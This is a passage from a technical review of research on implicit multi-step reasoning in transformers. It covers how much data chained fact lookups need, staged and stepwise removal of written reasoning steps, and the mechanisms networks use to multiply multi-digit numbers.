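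On the small data set, GPT-2 designs with up to 774 million parameters needed as many units as the 124-million-parameter one. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar result for networks that predict missing facts in a knowledge graph. With enough training, smaller networks reached the same lowest error as larger ones, and the smallest size that could do this grew roughly in proportion to a measure of the graph's complexity.

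### Why longer questions need so much data

Four-hop questions involve more facts than two-hop questions and draw on many more relation sequences (160,000 instead of 400, with 20 relations). To separate these two possible causes of the higher data requirement, Yao and colleagues limited which relations could appear in the first two hops of four-hop questions, while keeping all 20 in the last two. With only one relation allowed in each of the first two hops, the network needed one unit of data, and the requirement rose rapidly as they allowed more relations. They conclude that the main cause is the number of relation combinations, not the number of facts in each chain.

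The test supports this conclusion but does not fully separate the two causes. Starting every question with the same two relations reduces the number of possible questions to 40,000, the same as in the two-hop task. But the network can then memorise where those two relations lead from each of the 100 starting entities and treat the two hops as one, so it may be doing fewer than four lookups.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, offer an explanation of why combining steps requires more data. In their two-hop task, a random table turns the first two symbols into an intermediate result, and a second random table combines that result with a third symbol to give the answer. The network sees only the three symbols and the answer. To handle new inputs, it has to discover which opening pairs lead to the same intermediate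 result. The evidence comes from training examples in which different pairs precede the same third symbol and give the same answer, and such examples are rare in a small training set.

Suppose there are n symbols and a learner needs m such coincidences before it treats two pairs as interchangeable. Chang and colleagues prove that the required data grows roughly as n to the power 2.5 − 0.5/m. In their trained networks, the exponent was 2.26 for two hops, which corresponds to m of about 2, and 2.58 for three. The exponents hardly changed between networks of 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. With 100 symbols, the difference between the two exponents alone means a third hop needs about four times as much data.

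When the networks wrote out the intermediate results, the three-hop exponent fell to 1.76, and the exponents for two, three and five hops became nearly identical. Written steps removed most of the need for extra data with longer chains. Chang and colleagues suggest that their law accounts for the growth that Yao and colleagues found. The law does support the same cause, but it describes growth with the number of symbols, and Chang and colleagues measured direct training at only two chain lengths.

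### One layer for each hop

The four-hop network trained on 100 units seems to look up one entity after another. Yao and colleagues found that linear probes could read all three bridge entities and the answer from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. No other token consistently held all four. In the grokking experiments, the bridge entity appeared earlier, at the first relation. In Yao and colleagues' prompts, the relations come before the starting entity, so the network cannot begin the lookups at the relation tokens.

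Activation patching showed that the output depends on these entities. The researchers replaced the state at the last token with one from a question that differed in one entity of the chain. Changing the first bridge entity had the strongest effect in layer 1, and changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3. Later entities had their effects in deeper layers, and this ordering is good evidence of stepwise computation.

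They also trained shallower networks on the small data set, using as much data as the 12-layer network had needed:

| Layers | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Networks needed three layers to pass 90% accuracy on two hops, four layers on three hops and five on four. Stepwise computation would require one more layer per hop, and the pattern is far stronger than the formal depth bound predicts for networks of this size. But Yao and colleagues call these runs preliminary, and they did not check whether shallower networks would also pass 90% with more data or longer training.

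### Starting with easier questions

Yao and colleagues then tried adding shorter questions to the training data. In mixed training, the network sees all lengths together from the start. In staged training, it sees only two-hop questions at first, then two- and three-hop questions, and finally all three lengths. Both methods use the same shorter questions and the same total number of training steps. The table shows how many units of the longest questions each method needed to pass 80%:

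| Data set | Hops | Longest questions only | Mixed | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Large | 4 | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| Small | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Small | 4 | 20 | 10 | 5 |

The units leave out the shorter questions, so they somewhat overstate the largest saving. With those questions included, staged training on the large data set took 232,000 questions to learn four hops, still almost nine times fewer than the 2 million it took without stages.

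Yao and colleagues describe the gains from mixing as modest, which is fair for the large data set. On the small one, however, mixing at least halved the number of the longest questions needed. Results with mixing also varied widely between runs. With five units of four-hop questions, accuracy averaged 71% across three runs, with a standard deviation of 41 points.

To explain the advantage of stages, the researchers repeated their patching experiment throughout training. In the network that saw only four-hop questions, the layers responsible for the first three entities all became important at about step 17,000. The staged network learned the three lookups in order, one per stage, so each stage only had to add one lookup to a chain that already worked. When a network trains only on four-hop questions, learning the first lookup helps little until the other lookups can use its result.

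The patching results fit this account well but do not prove that the earlier lookups made the later ones easier to form. The learning-rate schedule also restarted at each stage but not in mixed training, which may have contributed to the difference.

A model that learns to answer questions with a given number of steps does not automatically learn to answer questions with one more. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, the best GPT-2 network reached 76% on two-hop questions about people who had appeared in two-hop statements during pretraining, but not in the questions it trained on afterwards. It scored only about 1% on three-hop questions about the same people.

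### Theory of learning from easy to hard

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, prove that shorter examples can make the difference between exponential and manageable cost. Their task starts with one of N objects, x, and computes

σₖ(πₖ(… σ₁(π₁(x)) …)),

where every σ and every π is a rearrangement of the N objects. The prompt gives the σs, while the network has to learn the πs from examples. As an everyday parallel, they imagine a prompt that says John plays quarterback and the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, the network must already know that a quarterback plays football.

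In principle, a number of examples roughly proportional to kN is enough to identify the πs. But if every example has the full k steps, a broad class of methods that learn only from averages over the data needs either a number of examples or an amount of computation that grows exponentially with k. Theorists often use these methods as a stand-in for gradient descent. The proof constructs a large family of candidate solutions that agree with one another hardly more often than chance, so the averages give almost no information about which candidate is right.

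The difficulty disappears if training starts with one step and moves to two, four, eight and so on. At each stage, one more layer learns to combine two chains of the previous length, so k steps need only log₂ k + 1 layers. The number of examples needed then grows as a polynomial in k and N. In an experiment that followed the proof's design, a five-layer network learned chains of 16 steps on five objects.

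This network merges steps in parallel, whereas the one Yao and colleagues examined looks them up one by one. Composition therefore does not always require one layer per hop. Networks that do need one per hop may do so because of the solutions ordinary training finds.

Wang, Nichani and colleagues also prove that training on a mix of all the lengths works. A layer gets no useful signal until the layer before it has learned its part, so the layers learn in order even without separate training stages. In an experiment, an ordinary transformer learned four-step chains from 100,000 examples of mixed length but failed when every example had four steps.

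The theorem assumes a simplified transformer with a separate output for each length and some weights already in a suitable form, so it is consistent with the poor results of mixing on Yao and colleagues' large data set. The exponential lower bound does not strictly apply to their experiments, because their networks always saw the single facts. The theory also cannot predict how much data a real network needs. For four steps and 100 objects, its guarantee requires more than 10¹⁴ examples.

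A learner that can request intermediate results needs far less supervision. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) study semiautomata. Their method breaks long sequences into shorter ones and chooses which states to request. The number of states it needs grows more slowly than any fixed power of the sequence length. Direct training never reveals those states, so the result shows more about how useful they are than about how to learn without them.

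### Is the growth exponential?

Data for only three hop counts can't establish an exponential law. Yao and colleagues never tried less than one unit for two hops, so the true requirement may be lower, and their other figures are only upper limits. On the large data set, three hops require between 5 and 10 units, and four hops between 50 and 100. A requirement proportional to the seventh power of the number of hops would fit these limits, at about 0.5, 8 and 60 units for two, three and four hops. On the small data set, the fifth power would fit.

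The exponential account explains the growth in data needed by the number of possible relation combinations. If that is right, the amount should grow faster with 20 relations than with 10, and it does. This makes an exponential more plausible than an arbitrary seventh power, but only tests on longer chains could settle the question, and Yao and colleagues stopped at four hops because of the computation required.

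*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of depths, enough to show how the required training grows with depth. The study used reinforcement learning to train language models on logic problems. The number of training steps needed closely followed a power of the proof depth, with an exponent between 1.05 and 2.60 depending on the kind of logic. Because these models write out their reasoning, the result isn't direct evidence about implicit reasoning.

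Training time is another complication. Most of Yao and colleagues' runs lasted 20,000 steps, and the four-hop runs on the large data set lasted 40,000. The grokking network described earlier needed about 700,000 steps to generalize on two-hop questions, so some of the smaller training sets might have been enough with much longer training. More data clearly reduced the training time needed in these experiments. A three-hop network trained on 20 units of data was perfect by step 5,000, when one trained on 10 units had reached only about 10%.

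In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence against a general exponential law. They used 200 entities and 10 relations, and added questions with one more hop each time the network reached 95% on the current length. Each length had 15,000 training questions, although the number of possible questions grew tenfold with each hop. A network that passed its data through the same four layers several times learned chains of 19 hops. It took more than 1.3 million training steps to master questions of up to four hops, and no more than about 8,000 for each further hop.

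Total data in this experiment grew only in proportion to the number of hops. Reusing the layers probably helped, because a lookup learned for one hop is then available for the next. Reuse cannot be the whole explanation, because ordinary networks with 8 to 24 layers also got past three hops on the same data, though not as far as looped networks of equal total depth. The results support the claim about depth over a much wider range than before. Networks that made six passes through the four layers learned 13 hops, and those that made eight passes learned 16, so each hop took roughly two layers of computation.

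Kohli and colleagues first had to rule out a shortcut. In an earlier version of their data, networks trained on up to 40 hops seemed to handle 80, but patching showed that they relied mainly on the last few relations. When relations are random, different entities often lead to the same one, so a long chain ends in nearly the same place wherever it starts. The researchers fixed this by making every relation a rearrangement of the entities, so that no two entities lead to the same one.

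Yao and colleagues' relations can map different entities to the same one, but after four random relations in a row, 100 starting entities still lead to about 31 different answers. The shortcut therefore cannot explain perfect accuracy on their four-hop questions. It may explain why a two-layer network scored 25% on four hops in the small data set, where guessing would give 2%.

Some long chains may not need step-by-step lookups. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to memorise the links of a large graph in which many separate paths leave a central point. Given the far end of a path, the network had to write out the path from the centre. The first move is hard because finding it by lookups requires tracing the whole path back. Learning to do this without guidance should take time exponential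 in the path's length, yet the networks succeeded on paths they had never seen as a whole.

The models had learned similar internal vectors for entities on the same path, so a single comparison could replace a long chain of lookups. This works because a path is simple enough to represent by the positions of the vectors. If 20 random relations led from every entity, being close to Jennifer would not reveal whether someone is her instructor or her teacher.

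## Can a model be trained to drop its written steps?

Staged training makes long problems learnable by starting with shorter ones. Another approach uses full-length problems throughout but starts with the steps written out. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) tried to train a network to carry out those steps in its layers instead of in text. A year later, Deng and colleagues found that deleting the steps a few tokens at a time was simpler and worked much better.

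### Copying a teacher's hidden states

The 2023 method starts with a teacher, a GPT-2 network that has learned to write its steps before the answer. Training then has three parts:

1. A student network learns to give the answer from the problem and a sample of the teacher's hidden states. The teacher has one state per layer for every token of its written steps. The researchers take one from each layer along a diagonal, from the lowest layer at the first token to the highest layer at a later one.
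2. A third network, the emulator, learns to predict those states from the problem alone.
3. The researchers connect the emulator to the student and train the two together on final answers, without using the written steps.

Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of states. On multiplication of two four-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small scored 100% on validation problems with the diagonal but only 30% when every state came from the first token. The third part of the training raised GPT-2 Medium's score on the GSM8K word problems from 9.4% to 21.9%. Before this part, the researchers could translate the emulator's predictions into words that resembled the teacher's steps. Afterwards they no longer could, so the system may have stopped following those steps.

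With 12 layers, GPT-2 Small reached 0.97 accuracy on 4-by-4-digit multiplication, against 0.29 with direct training. On 5-by-5 it reached 0.10, while GPT-2 Medium, with 24 layers, reached 0.96. Deng and colleagues suggested that the method might need enough layers for the intermediate calculations. But the 2024 method solved 5-by-5 multiplication with the same 12 layers, so the network had enough depth. The limit more likely came from the distillation, which compresses all the steps into one state per layer at a single position.

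### Removing the steps a few tokens at a time

Stepwise internalization, which Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a single network throughout. Call the problem x, the tokens of the written steps z₁ to zₘ, and the answer y. The network first trains on everything, with the loss

−log P(y, z₁, …, zₘ | x),

which is small when the network gives the correct steps and answer a high probability. After the first s tokens have gone, the loss becomes

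−log P(y, zₛ₊₁, …, zₘ | x).

Once s reaches m, only −log P(y | x) is left in the loss, as in direct training. The two methods therefore end with the same training text and objective, but stepwise internalization reaches this point with weights already trained to produce the steps.

The number of removed tokens grows steadily:

s(t) = ⌊Δt / T⌋,

where t counts training steps, T is the number of training steps in one pass through the data, and Δ is the number of tokens to remove per pass. For multiplication, Δ was 8. A 9-by-9 problem has 246 tokens of written steps, so removing them all takes about 31 passes, at a rate of one token every 3,200 training steps or so.

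In the earlier example, 12 × 34 = 48 + 360 = 408, every number has its units first, so the network reads 2 1 × 4 3:

| Stage | Steps left in the training text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

At stage 1, the network has to write the 4 of 48 without having written the 8. From stage 2 on, 48 no longer appears, but the network still has to add it to 360 to get the answer.

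Each removal changes the task abruptly, and Deng and colleagues found that this could destabilise training. The optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, scales its updates using running averages from earlier training. These averages become misleading when the loss suddenly changes, so the researchers reset them at every removal. They also sometimes removed extra tokens, to give the network some training on the next stage before it began. The probability of removing o extra tokens is proportional to e^(−4o), so at least one is removed about 2% of the time.

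### Results on multiplication and word problems

The table compares the methods on GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 test problems of each size:

| Training | 4-by-4 | 5-by-5 | 7-by-7 | 9-by-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps kept | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Direct training | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Distillation from a teacher | 0.97 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Stepwise internalization | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

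On 9-by-9 problems, the internalized network was almost as accurate as the one that wrote its steps, and 11 times as fast. GPT-4 scored 0.00 on these problems even when it wrote out its steps, although it had only five examples in its prompt and no special training.

Direct training does not always fail this badly. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Ruoqi Shen and others taught GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits without written steps by training it on a mix of shorter and longer problems. As with chained facts, easier examples can provide some of the guidance that direct training on hard problems lacks.

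Deng and colleagues also point out that the network has only 12 layers, far fewer than the number of steps in a 9-by-9 multiplication. The result is less surprising than this comparison makes it seem, because the network makes a fresh pass through its layers for each of the answer's 17 or 18 digits and can work out many of the digit products in parallel.

GSM8K is a stricter test in this respect, because a typical answer is a single token. Deng and colleagues trained on about 378,000 problems, most of them generated by GPT-4, with the steps reduced to bare equations:

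| Training | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | Phi-3 3.8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps kept | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Direct training | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Distillation from a teacher | 0.20 | 0.22 | – | – |
| Stepwise internalization | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

Stepwise internalization beat direct training on all four models, but the gains varied. Mistral 7B gained 13 points, while Phi-3 gained only 3, even though it did best of the four when it wrote out its steps.

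Word problems are harder to internalize than multiplication, probably because each one needs its own sequence of operations, while multiplication always follows the same procedure. For a word problem, the network has to work out the sequence as well as carry it out. The length of the written steps cannot explain the difference, since word problems typically have only about 20 tokens of steps, against 246 for a 9-by-9 multiplication.

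### How fragile is the removal?

Deng and colleagues tested the parts of their method on 7-by-7 multiplication. Even with the full method, accuracy briefly fell to zero during training before recovering. Without the random extra removals, it fell to zero after about 50 tokens had been removed and never fully recovered. Without the optimizer resets, the same happened at around 100 tokens. Training also failed when they removed 16 tokens per pass instead of 8.

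The outcome can also depend on chance. Two runs on 9-by-9 multiplication used the standard rate of 8 tokens per pass and differed only in their random seed. One network solved the task after losing all its written steps, and the other did not. The score of 0.99 is therefore what a successful run can achieve, not a measure of how often runs succeed.

Removing tokens from the end of the steps instead of the beginning worked much worse. Deng and colleagues suspect that the network can spread the work of early steps across all the positions of the problem. Late steps depend on the early ones, so the network has to fit them into the few positions just before the answer.

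Tsilivis and colleagues found the same difference on chains of additions modulo 3, 5 and 7. Removing steps from the beginning succeeded in about a third of runs, and removing them from the end succeeded in none. They attribute this to the fixed vector that their networks learn for each position. When steps are removed from the beginning, the network always does the newly compressed calculation at the same position, right after the problem, whereas removing them from the end moves that position at every stage. Both explanations are plausible, but neither group tested its own directly.

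On 11-by-11 multiplication, GPT-2 Small's accuracy fell to zero when all the written steps were removed. A version from partway through the removal still scored over 0.7 and was four times as fast as one that wrote every step. Deng and colleagues also tried writing the steps in a layout that adds the partial products in pairs. With this layout, accuracy reached 0.95 on 9-by-9 multiplication, but the model still failed on 11-by-11.

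### Guidance without a scratchpad

Stepwise internalization uses written steps to guide training but eventually removes them, so the network has to hold any intermediate results it still needs in its hidden states.

Without a scratchpad at test time, a 12-layer network trained by gradually removing its written steps scores 0.99 on 9-by-9 multiplication, while a 12-layer network trained directly scores 0.00. A network of this size can therefore represent a solution that direct training failed to find. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Of Thought Compression*, offer a possible reason. In their analysis of a simpler task, the training signal shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs the network must combine at once. Removing a few tokens at a time may help because each stage adds only a little to what the network must combine.

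It is less clear how much losing the scratchpad matters. Deng and colleagues attribute the failure on 11-by-11-digit multiplication to the network's limited capacity, which would mean its hidden states cannot replace all of the written steps. But training also fails by chance on smaller problems, so the 11-by-11 result alone does not show that the network reached a capacity limit.

### What later work changed

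Later results on word problems were less encouraging. In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) applied stepwise internalization to LLaMA-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The model scored 19.0% on GSM8K, compared with 30.9% after direct training. GPT-2 Small scored only 3.2% with stepwise internalization when the steps included ordinary sentences as well as equations, compared with 19.1% after direct training. In the 2024 experiments, direct training had scored only 13%. Using the 19.1% score as the baseline instead would cut the original gain for GPT-2 Small from 17 points to 11.

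These are single runs by a group proposing a rival method, and stepwise internalization is known to vary between runs. Still, they suggest that a removal schedule that works for one model and short equations may need retuning for other models or wordier steps.

Shen and colleagues' own method replaces the written steps with six vectors that the network computes one after another before answering. It scored 43.7% with GPT-2 Small and 55.6% with LLaMA. *Sep-Latent* (2026), which also uses vectors in place of text, reports 56.8% on a version of the same LLaMA model, slightly above the 56.2% for written steps. Such methods give the network extra computation before it answers, so they keep part of what the scratchpad provides.

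Other researchers have simplified the removal schedule or done without one. Tsilivis and colleagues trained on all the stages at once, choosing at random how many steps to leave in and adding a token that specifies the output length. On chains of modular additions, a single network learned both to answer directly and to write out every step. This avoids choosing a removal rate, and a user can still ask for the steps. It is less clear whether the method would work for multiplication or word problems, especially as mixing question lengths did little to reduce the data Yao and colleagues needed on their larger set of chained facts.

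In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also removed the written steps in stages, but used fewer stages by removing steps in groups. Their network has to learn which 16 of 30 bits matter and compute the parity of those 16. The written steps combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on for four levels. Removing one step at a time would take 15 stages. They removed a whole level at a time, and a four-layer network reached 100% accuracy in four stages.

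Faster removal failed for Deng and colleagues. It may have worked here because the results on one level do not depend on each other, so a single layer can compute all of them. But the researchers built much of this solution into the network by deciding in advance which layer would handle which level. They also replaced the removed steps with blank tokens instead of deleting them, which left the network extra positions to compute in. The experiment shows that steps can be removed quickly when their structure is known, but a typical word problem does not come with that structure laid out.

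Newer models often write much longer reasoning. In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) tried to remove all of it at once. They gave one copy of Qwen3-4B both the problem and its reasoning, which averages about 2,300 tokens on GSM8K, and gave a second copy only the problem. They trained the second copy to match the first's predictions. It reached about 92%, close to the 94% the original model scored with its full reasoning.

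On GSM8K, however, the trained model still writes out a solution before its final answer, and it already scored 86% this way before the training. On graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match, the trained model wrote only about 70 tokens. Its accuracy fell from 29% before training to 12%, compared with 92% with full reasoning. The good GSM8K score is therefore weak evidence that the model can do without written steps.

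The best GSM8K score for answers without written steps is now far above Mistral 7B's 51%. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) reports 90.2% for one model when it had to answer immediately. But the median across 29 models was 25.9%, compared with 91.9% with written steps. Larger models tend to do better, at least within one family. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found 23.1% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 39.9% for Qwen-2.5-32B.

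Ministral 3 8B, a recent model from the company behind Mistral 7B, scored 93.2% with written steps but only 23.9% without them. The second score is less than half of what Mistral 7B achieved after stepwise internalization, although Mistral 7B had the advantage of training on hundreds of thousands of similar problems. Ministral's two scores still show that a model can become much better at written reasoning without becoming good at answering directly.

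## How does a model multiply after its written steps are removed?

A high score on multiplication shows that stepwise internalization can work, but not how the network multiplies without the written steps. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined the smallest network they found that succeeds, which has two layers with four attention heads each. They trained it from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, written with the units digit first, and removed eight tokens of the written steps per pass through the data. After 13 passes, it scored 100% on new problems.

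A network of the same design, trained directly on the same problems, got only about 1% of products entirely right. Neither training it for 60 passes nor using a network with 12 layers and eight heads improved the result. The small network still got about 81% of digits right. If errors fell evenly and independently across the eight digits of the answer, about 19% of products would be entirely right (0.81 to the eighth power). The errors must therefore cluster in particular positions.

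### One running total per column

Number the digits of each factor from the units upwards, so that 12 has a₀ = 2 and a₁ = 1, and 34 has b₀ = 4 and b₁ = 3. The product aᵢbⱼ belongs in column i + j of the answer. For each column k, let

sₖ = the sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k

ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10

rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ / 10⌋

Here cₖ is the answer digit, rₖ is the carry into the next column, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. Nothing carries into the first column. For 12 × 34:

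| Column k | Products | sₖ | Carry in | ĉₖ | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 × 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The digits 8, 0 and 4, with the units first, make 408.

The last digit of the running total ĉₖ is the answer digit and the rest is the carry, so ĉₖ contains everything the calculation needs from the columns so far. In a four-digit multiplication, ĉ₃ combines four products with a carry that depends on six more. Bai and colleagues call this a long-range dependency.

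A person would pass the carry from one column to the next, but there is another way to get the same total:

ĉₖ = ⌊sₖ + sₖ₋₁/10 + sₖ₋₂/100 + …⌋

Each column counts a tenth as much as the one after it. For the last digit of the example, 3 + 10/10 + 8/100 is 4.08, which rounds down to 4. A network could therefore add all the products at once, with suitable weights, instead of working out the carries one by one.

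The written steps in the training text differed from both of these methods and did not include column totals. For 8331 × 5015, the steps multiplied 8331 by one digit of 5015 at a time and added each result to a running total, starting with 41,655 + 83,310 = 124,965.

### Storing digit pairs and collecting them

In the successful network, each first-layer head attends to about two digits at a time, typically one from each factor. The hidden state at that position then holds information about the pair, and second-layer heads at later positions retrieve the pairs needed to compute the next answer digit.

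To predict c₂, for example, the network needs a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂ for the column itself, and the products from the two lower columns for the carry. The second layer reads from several earlier positions, including these:

| Position | Digit pairs that the first layer has gathered there |
|---|---|
| b₀ | a₂ and b₀ |
| b₂ | a₁ and b₁; a₀ and b₂ |
| c₀ | a₁ and b₀; a₀ and b₁ |

The position c₀ is part of the answer, so the network can also store information at the positions of digits it has already written. Bai and colleagues are unsure how the network obtains the remaining product, a₀b₀, which has little influence on c₂.

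The network probably does not pass finished carries from one digit to the next. Bai and colleagues could decode the finished total ĉₖ from the second layer, but the second layer at the next position receives only the first layer's outputs. The network therefore has to collect the earlier products again for each digit. This looks more like a parallel shortcut than a copy of the written procedure, although nobody has shown that the network uses the weighted sum above.

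A head that attends to two digits outputs a weighted average of their vectors, so it adds the vectors rather than multiplying them. Bai and colleagues describe the possible outputs as a Minkowski sum, the set of points obtained by adding any member of one set to any member of another. Different pairs of digits generally produce different points, so an MLP could convert each point into the right product. If the head weights both digits equally, 3 and 4 produce the same point as 4 and 3, which is harmless because their products are equal.

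The network's final hidden states also arrange the digits 0 to 9 in two parallel pentagons, one for even digits and one for odd, with digits that differ by 5 directly opposite each other. A digit's pentagon depends on whether it is even or odd, and its position on that pentagon depends on its remainder after division by 5. These two properties are enough to identify any digit. For instance, 7 is the only odd digit with remainder 2.

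This is a Fourier representation, meaning that it describes each digit n by the heights of a few waves:

1, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), cos(2πn/5), sin(2πn/5), (−1)ⁿ

The last wave separates odd digits from even ones, and the others place the digits around circles. This layout suits multiplication because answer digits are remainders modulo 10, which also wrap around from 9 to 0. The six functions reproduced the final hidden states with a median fit (R²) of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and random numbers would average about 0.56.

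The directly trained network showed no obvious pattern of this kind. However, the comparison used the states that predict c₂, and the network did eventually learn that digit. A regular arrangement of digits may therefore make multiplication easier without being necessary for every digit.

Two other comparisons relate more directly to the failure. Bai and colleagues randomly changed one digit of a problem and measured how much each answer digit's score changed, using 1,000 problems for every combination. In the internalized network, each answer digit responded to the input digits it depends on. In the directly trained network, the middle answer digits did not respond properly to the earlier input digits. Linear probes also recovered ĉₖ much more accurately from the internalized network than from the directly trained one.

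Changing digits shows that the answer depends on the right inputs, and the attention patterns suggest how those inputs reach the output. But Bai and colleagues did not test whether replacing a stored pair with another changes the answer accordingly, so there is less evidence that the model stores pairs than that its answer depends on the right inputs.

### Why the middle digits are hardest

The directly trained network learned c₀ and c₁ first, then the top digit c₇, and later c₂. It never learned c₃ to c₆. Once it had learned the other digits, only these four still had sizeable error, and further training did not reduce it. The 12-layer network stopped improving in the same way.

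The units digit is easy to learn because it depends only on a₀ and b₀. The top digit can depend on every digit of both factors, through a long run of carries, but the leading digits usually settle it. For example, 8.3 × 5.0 ≈ 41 is enough to show that 8331 × 5015 starts with a 4. A digit can therefore have long-range dependencies and still be easy to learn. The middle digits are hard because they involve many products and a rough estimate does not help.

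*Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that supports this. One-layer networks were tested on multiplying five-digit numbers by different kinds of multiplier. When the multiplier's middle three digits were all zero, as in 30,007, the two rows of the long multiplication overlapped only in c₄ and c₅. With answers written units first, accuracy was 34% on c₄ and just over 42% on c₅, but at least 96% on every other digit. When all five digits of the multiplier could vary, accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10%, the same as guessing.

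In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) studied the order in which networks learn the digits of an answer in simpler arithmetic. Networks that multiplied numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit learned the units digit early and the other digits from the highest down. This held when the answer was written in a different order. Networks that added four numbers of up to three digits learned the top digit first and the units digit last, even when the answer started with the units.

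Zhao and colleagues explain the order in which the network learns the digits using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells us about another. When two numbers are added, the hundreds digit of one of them gives some information about the thousands digit of the sum. But a single input digit gives no information about a lower digit of the sum unless the carry out of that column is also known. The network may therefore learn the top digit first and use what it has learned about carries to help it learn the next.

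To test this, they kept the answers correct but stopped training the network on the thousands digit. Its error on the other three digits stayed near 90%, the same as guessing, for 800,000 training steps. The network seems to have needed to learn the thousands digit before it could learn the others.

A similar explanation would fit the failure on four-digit multiplication, although they did not study products of two long numbers. Little can be inferred about a middle digit of the product from a single input digit, and the outer digits, which the network learns first, apparently don't help enough.

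### A hint during training

If the missing piece is the running total, then teaching the network to compute it should fix the problem. Bai and colleagues returned to direct training and attached a small linear output to each of two second-layer heads. While the network learned to give the answer, these outputs had to predict ĉₖ at every answer digit:

total loss = answer loss + λ × average of (prediction − ĉₖ)²

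where λ sets how much the second part counts. The same two-layer design now reached 99%, without any written steps in training. It still learned the outer digits first, but then worked inwards and mastered c₅ last. The extra outputs serve only to guide training, and the network does not need them to answer.

The repaired network's attention patterns were similar to the internalized network's, but it also had a head that attended at once to all the digits needed for an answer digit. The two networks may therefore not compute the product in exactly the same way.

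As with Deng and colleagues' longer multiplications, direct training failed to find a solution that the network could represent, in this case with only two layers. The network found a solution when training removed the written steps gradually or included labels for one intermediate quantity. This is strong evidence that the original failure came from a lack of guidance rather than a lack of depth.

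The added loss is limited because someone has to know in advance that ĉₖ is the quantity to teach, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge.

### Direct training can also succeed

Bai and colleagues conclude more broadly that the standard training method, gradient descent on next-token prediction, does not encourage transformers to learn the right dependencies. Several experiments show that whether transformers learn them depends heavily on the training data and how the numbers are written.

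Qiu and colleagues started with a one-layer network that scored 0% on five-digit multiplication. Adding layers raised accuracy to 1.6%, and then having the network write the answer from the units digit up raised it to 8.7%. Accuracy reached 99.9% only when they also added more easy problems, in which the multiplier had at most one nonzero digit. The rows of partial products do not overlap in these problems, so a network can learn to multiply and carry before it has to combine rows.

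The long-multiplication experiment that Deng and colleagues cite also relied on easy problems. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) used 300,000 training problems of mixed lengths, padded shorter numbers with zeros to a fixed length, and wrote the product with its units digit first. The network scored at least 99% on factors of up to 12 digits. In a related test with factors of up to 10 digits, they varied how often one-digit factors appeared. The network got every four-by-four-digit test problem right when such factors were fairly common and every one wrong when there were none.

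Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, found that formatting alone can make a large difference. They trained a six-layer network directly on a million four-digit multiplications, with the highest digit first. In the usual compact format, it scored 1%. With a space between digits, three runs scored 78%, 80% and 89%. The compact format had only one run, but ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

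Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the spaces help because a space has no value of its own, which leaves its hidden state free to predict the next digit. The hidden state at a digit normally has to represent that digit as well. The spaces also give the network more positions to compute in and may help it line up the columns. The researchers have not yet separated these effects.

They also tested whether the network uses the carry. They paired problems with the same or nearly the same column sum s₃ but different carries into that column (5 and 10), then swapped the hidden states at the space just before c₃. In the best network, swapping after the third layer changed the answer digit as the new carry predicted in 46% of cases, and swapping after the fifth did so in 84%. In column 4, the carry first appeared at the space before the neighbouring digit and reached column 4's own space later.

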